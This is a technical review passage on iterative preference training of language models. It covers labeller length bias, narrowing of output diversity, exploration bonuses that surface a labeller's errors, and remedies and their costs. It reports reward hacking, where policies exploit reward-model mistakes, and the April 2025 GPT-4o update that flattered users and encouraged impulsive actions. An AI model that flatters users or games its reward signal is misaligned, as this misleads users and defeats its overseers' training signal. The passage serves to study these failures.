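A preference for longer responses is one of the easiest labeller biases to measure. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO made responses almost three times as long as GPT-4's. The raw win rate rose quickly, but the length-controlled win rate was only 12%. Adding a length penalty raised the length-controlled rate to 50.5%. Xiong and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in their 7-billion-parameter experiment.

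A labeller that prefers shorter replies pushes the model towards shorter replies. The judge in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) preferred the shorter reply in 68% of the pairs on which the labels agreed, and one DPO run cut reply length by about two thirds. Training only on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters still shortened replies to 170 characters, because the colloquial style that the judge preferred tends to be brief. Adding an imitation loss with a weight of 0.1 kept replies at 213 characters, within the target range, and preserved the style. A weight of 0.3 kept replies at 246 characters but removed the style.

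Reward models also err in different directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they prefer correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. A model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. AllenAI-Llama-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 56% and 81%. After a correction for length bias, the DeBERTa model scored about 46% in both cases, so its higher score on wordy solutions probably came from a preference for length.

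Models trained on an AI judge's labels can pick up the judge's biases. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer than training on labels from a simple rule based on model size. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers is the likely cause.

Checking the stored data may not reveal a length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on its training pairs but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Length-controlled win rates, the usual correction, do not fully remove the effect of length. Telling one model to write shorter or longer answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. That range is as large as most of the gains from exploration bonuses on the same benchmark, so differences in length could still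 explain part of those gains.

### How narrower output weakens exploration

Some loss of variety follows directly from the objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the KL-regularised optimum gives the majority's preference far more than its share. If the reference uses two synonyms equally often and 55% of annotators prefer the first, the Gibbs policy uses the first 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.05. This increase illustrates the point in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) that a lower β reduces diversity further.

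In a loop, this narrowing also reduces what the next round can learn. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers are of an unusual kind, and each round collects 10,000 pairs. The first round contains about 200 such answers, so their relative reward can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.14. An underestimate of 0.2 is quite possible. At β = 0.1, that underestimate makes these answers about seven times rarer, so the second round contains only 27, too few to correct the mistake reliably. If the KL reference moves with the policy and the error persists, the third round contains about four and the fourth probably none.

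Measurements of this effect come mainly from tasks with checkable answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning raises the success rate of a single attempt but can lower the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. For example, a model that solves every problem on 20% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving each problem within 16 attempts. If training makes it solve 60% of problems every time and the rest never, its single-attempt success rate triples, but it now solves only 60% of problems within 16 attempts. Sampling no longer produces correct answers to learn from on the other 40%.

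*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that as a model's answers to questions it has solved become less varied, so do its answers to unsolved questions, where variety would be most useful. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) argues from a bandit model that a KL penalty can preserve diversity but cannot raise it above its starting level. The Gibbs formula explains this for equally good responses, because it keeps their original proportions. But if a rare response is better than the common ones, the optimum can be more varied than the reference, as it was in the three-response example at β = 1.

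Variety also doesn't always fall when training and labelling run in a loop. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, the spread of possible outputs at first grew along with the trait, and it fell only in runs that became incoherent. The models were finding more ways to express the same trait, which does little to help find better answers.

Choosing pairs carefully may delay the decline. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), iterative DPO on randomly chosen pairs improved for one or two rounds and then got worse. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins gave steady gains over three rounds, with 30,000 prompts in total. Using 15,000 of those prompts in the first round and 5,000 in the last worked much better than the reverse. This fits the theoretical result that online DPO needs a large first batch.

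### How optimism can find the labeller's mistakes

Deliberate exploration counters narrowing but depends more on the labeller. An exploration bonus makes unfamiliar responses more common, and a labeller is likely to be less accurate on them, especially if it is a reward model trained on ordinary answers.

Suppose there are 100 unfamiliar kinds of answer, all as good as the usual one, and the labeller's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. An optimistic learner that tries all 100 will find one that the labeller overrates by about 2.5. A passive learner that tries only five will find one overrated by about 1.2. As labels accumulate, the optimistic learner's uncertainty about the overrated kind disappears and the exploration bonus fades, but the policy keeps producing it because the labeller still overrates it.

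This problem comes from errors that the labeller repeats every time, not from random noise in individual labels, which averages out. The experiments with exploration bonuses did not measure how accurate their labellers were on the responses that the bonuses added, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, user feedback helped produce an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

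According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, if the primary signal penalises flattery by 1 and user feedback rewards it by 2, flattery increases the total reward once user feedback makes up more than a third of the total weight. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

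The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback. In a small trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, a trial that measures their approval will favour the same answers as the training signal did.

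The case provides little evidence about exploration. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and training data. In its account, OpenAI does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, explain how it chose which responses users saw, or mention an exploration bonus. With the same users as labellers, more exploration might even have made things worse by finding more effective flattery sooner.

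### What the remedies cost

Keeping old comparisons preserves evidence about behaviour that the current policy no longer shows. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) found that retraining a reward model only on comparisons between the newest and the previous policy made it slightly worse. But retraining on all the comparisons takes more computation than retraining on only the newest batch. If each round adds an equal batch, four rounds process 10 batches instead of four, and 20 rounds process 210 instead of 20. Old mistakes and outdated preferences also stay in the data.

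**Mixing stored and new comparisons** can reduce the number of new labels. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, add γ randomly drawn stored pairs to XPO's data in each round, so γ = 0 gives XPO itself. Their bound on the shortfall after T rounds is proportional to

√((1 + γ/T) · S/T),

leaving out logarithms and the reward range, where S measures how much remains to explore. Stored pairs reduce S but increase the first factor. At γ = T that factor doubles, so the bound improves only if the stored pairs cut S by more than half.

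In a simulation by Bose and colleagues with 500 responses and 100 features, combining 500 stored pairs with online learning gave a smaller shortfall than purely offline or online methods with the same total number of labels. They also claim to beat the theoretical limits of both methods when the stored data cover most feature directions. Their proof drops the terms for well-covered directions, but at γ = T each of these terms is still at least about log 2, so the proof doesn't establish the claim. The analysis also assumes that all labels follow the same Bradley–Terry model. If the stored labels have a bias that the new ones lack, mixing the two reintroduces that bias in every round.

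Restarting from the reference model removes unwanted behaviours the policy has learned and restores some of its variety. Wolf and colleagues found it the most reliable choice, and it mostly stopped traits from growing in the DPO experiments. But each round has to repeat the earlier optimisation, and the policy can't build on rare skills it has just learned. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights is a compromise. It produced steady improvement from round to round but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most severely.

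**Anticipating how the reward model will change** is a newer idea. Gauthier and colleagues penalise responses that the reward model overrates, with a larger penalty if retraining would change their scores more. Computing this directly requires the labeller to judge candidates while the policy is still choosing among them. An indirect version avoids this by comparing two successive reward models and treating a fall in a response's score as a sign that it was overrated. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the direct version won 63% of comparisons with standard training, excluding ties, and the indirect version won 55%. The indirect version's lead is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.029 in a one-sided test and about 0.06 in a two-sided test.

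Held-out labellers evaluate the policy but never supply its training labels. They can reveal the training labeller's errors if they don't make the same ones. For example, the DeBERTa model and AllenAI-Llama-8B would disagree about many long answers. Two reward models trained on similar data, or two groups of users who both enjoy flattery, would be much less useful as a check on each other.

These checks use labels that could have improved the policy. Detecting a fall in win rate from 50% to 48% at two standard errors takes about 2,500 comparisons. Even simulated checks can be slow. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, four rounds of training took about 35 hours per run on one processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours. A held-out labeller also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose between versions of the policy, because the chosen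 version may be the one that best exploits the labeller's mistakes.
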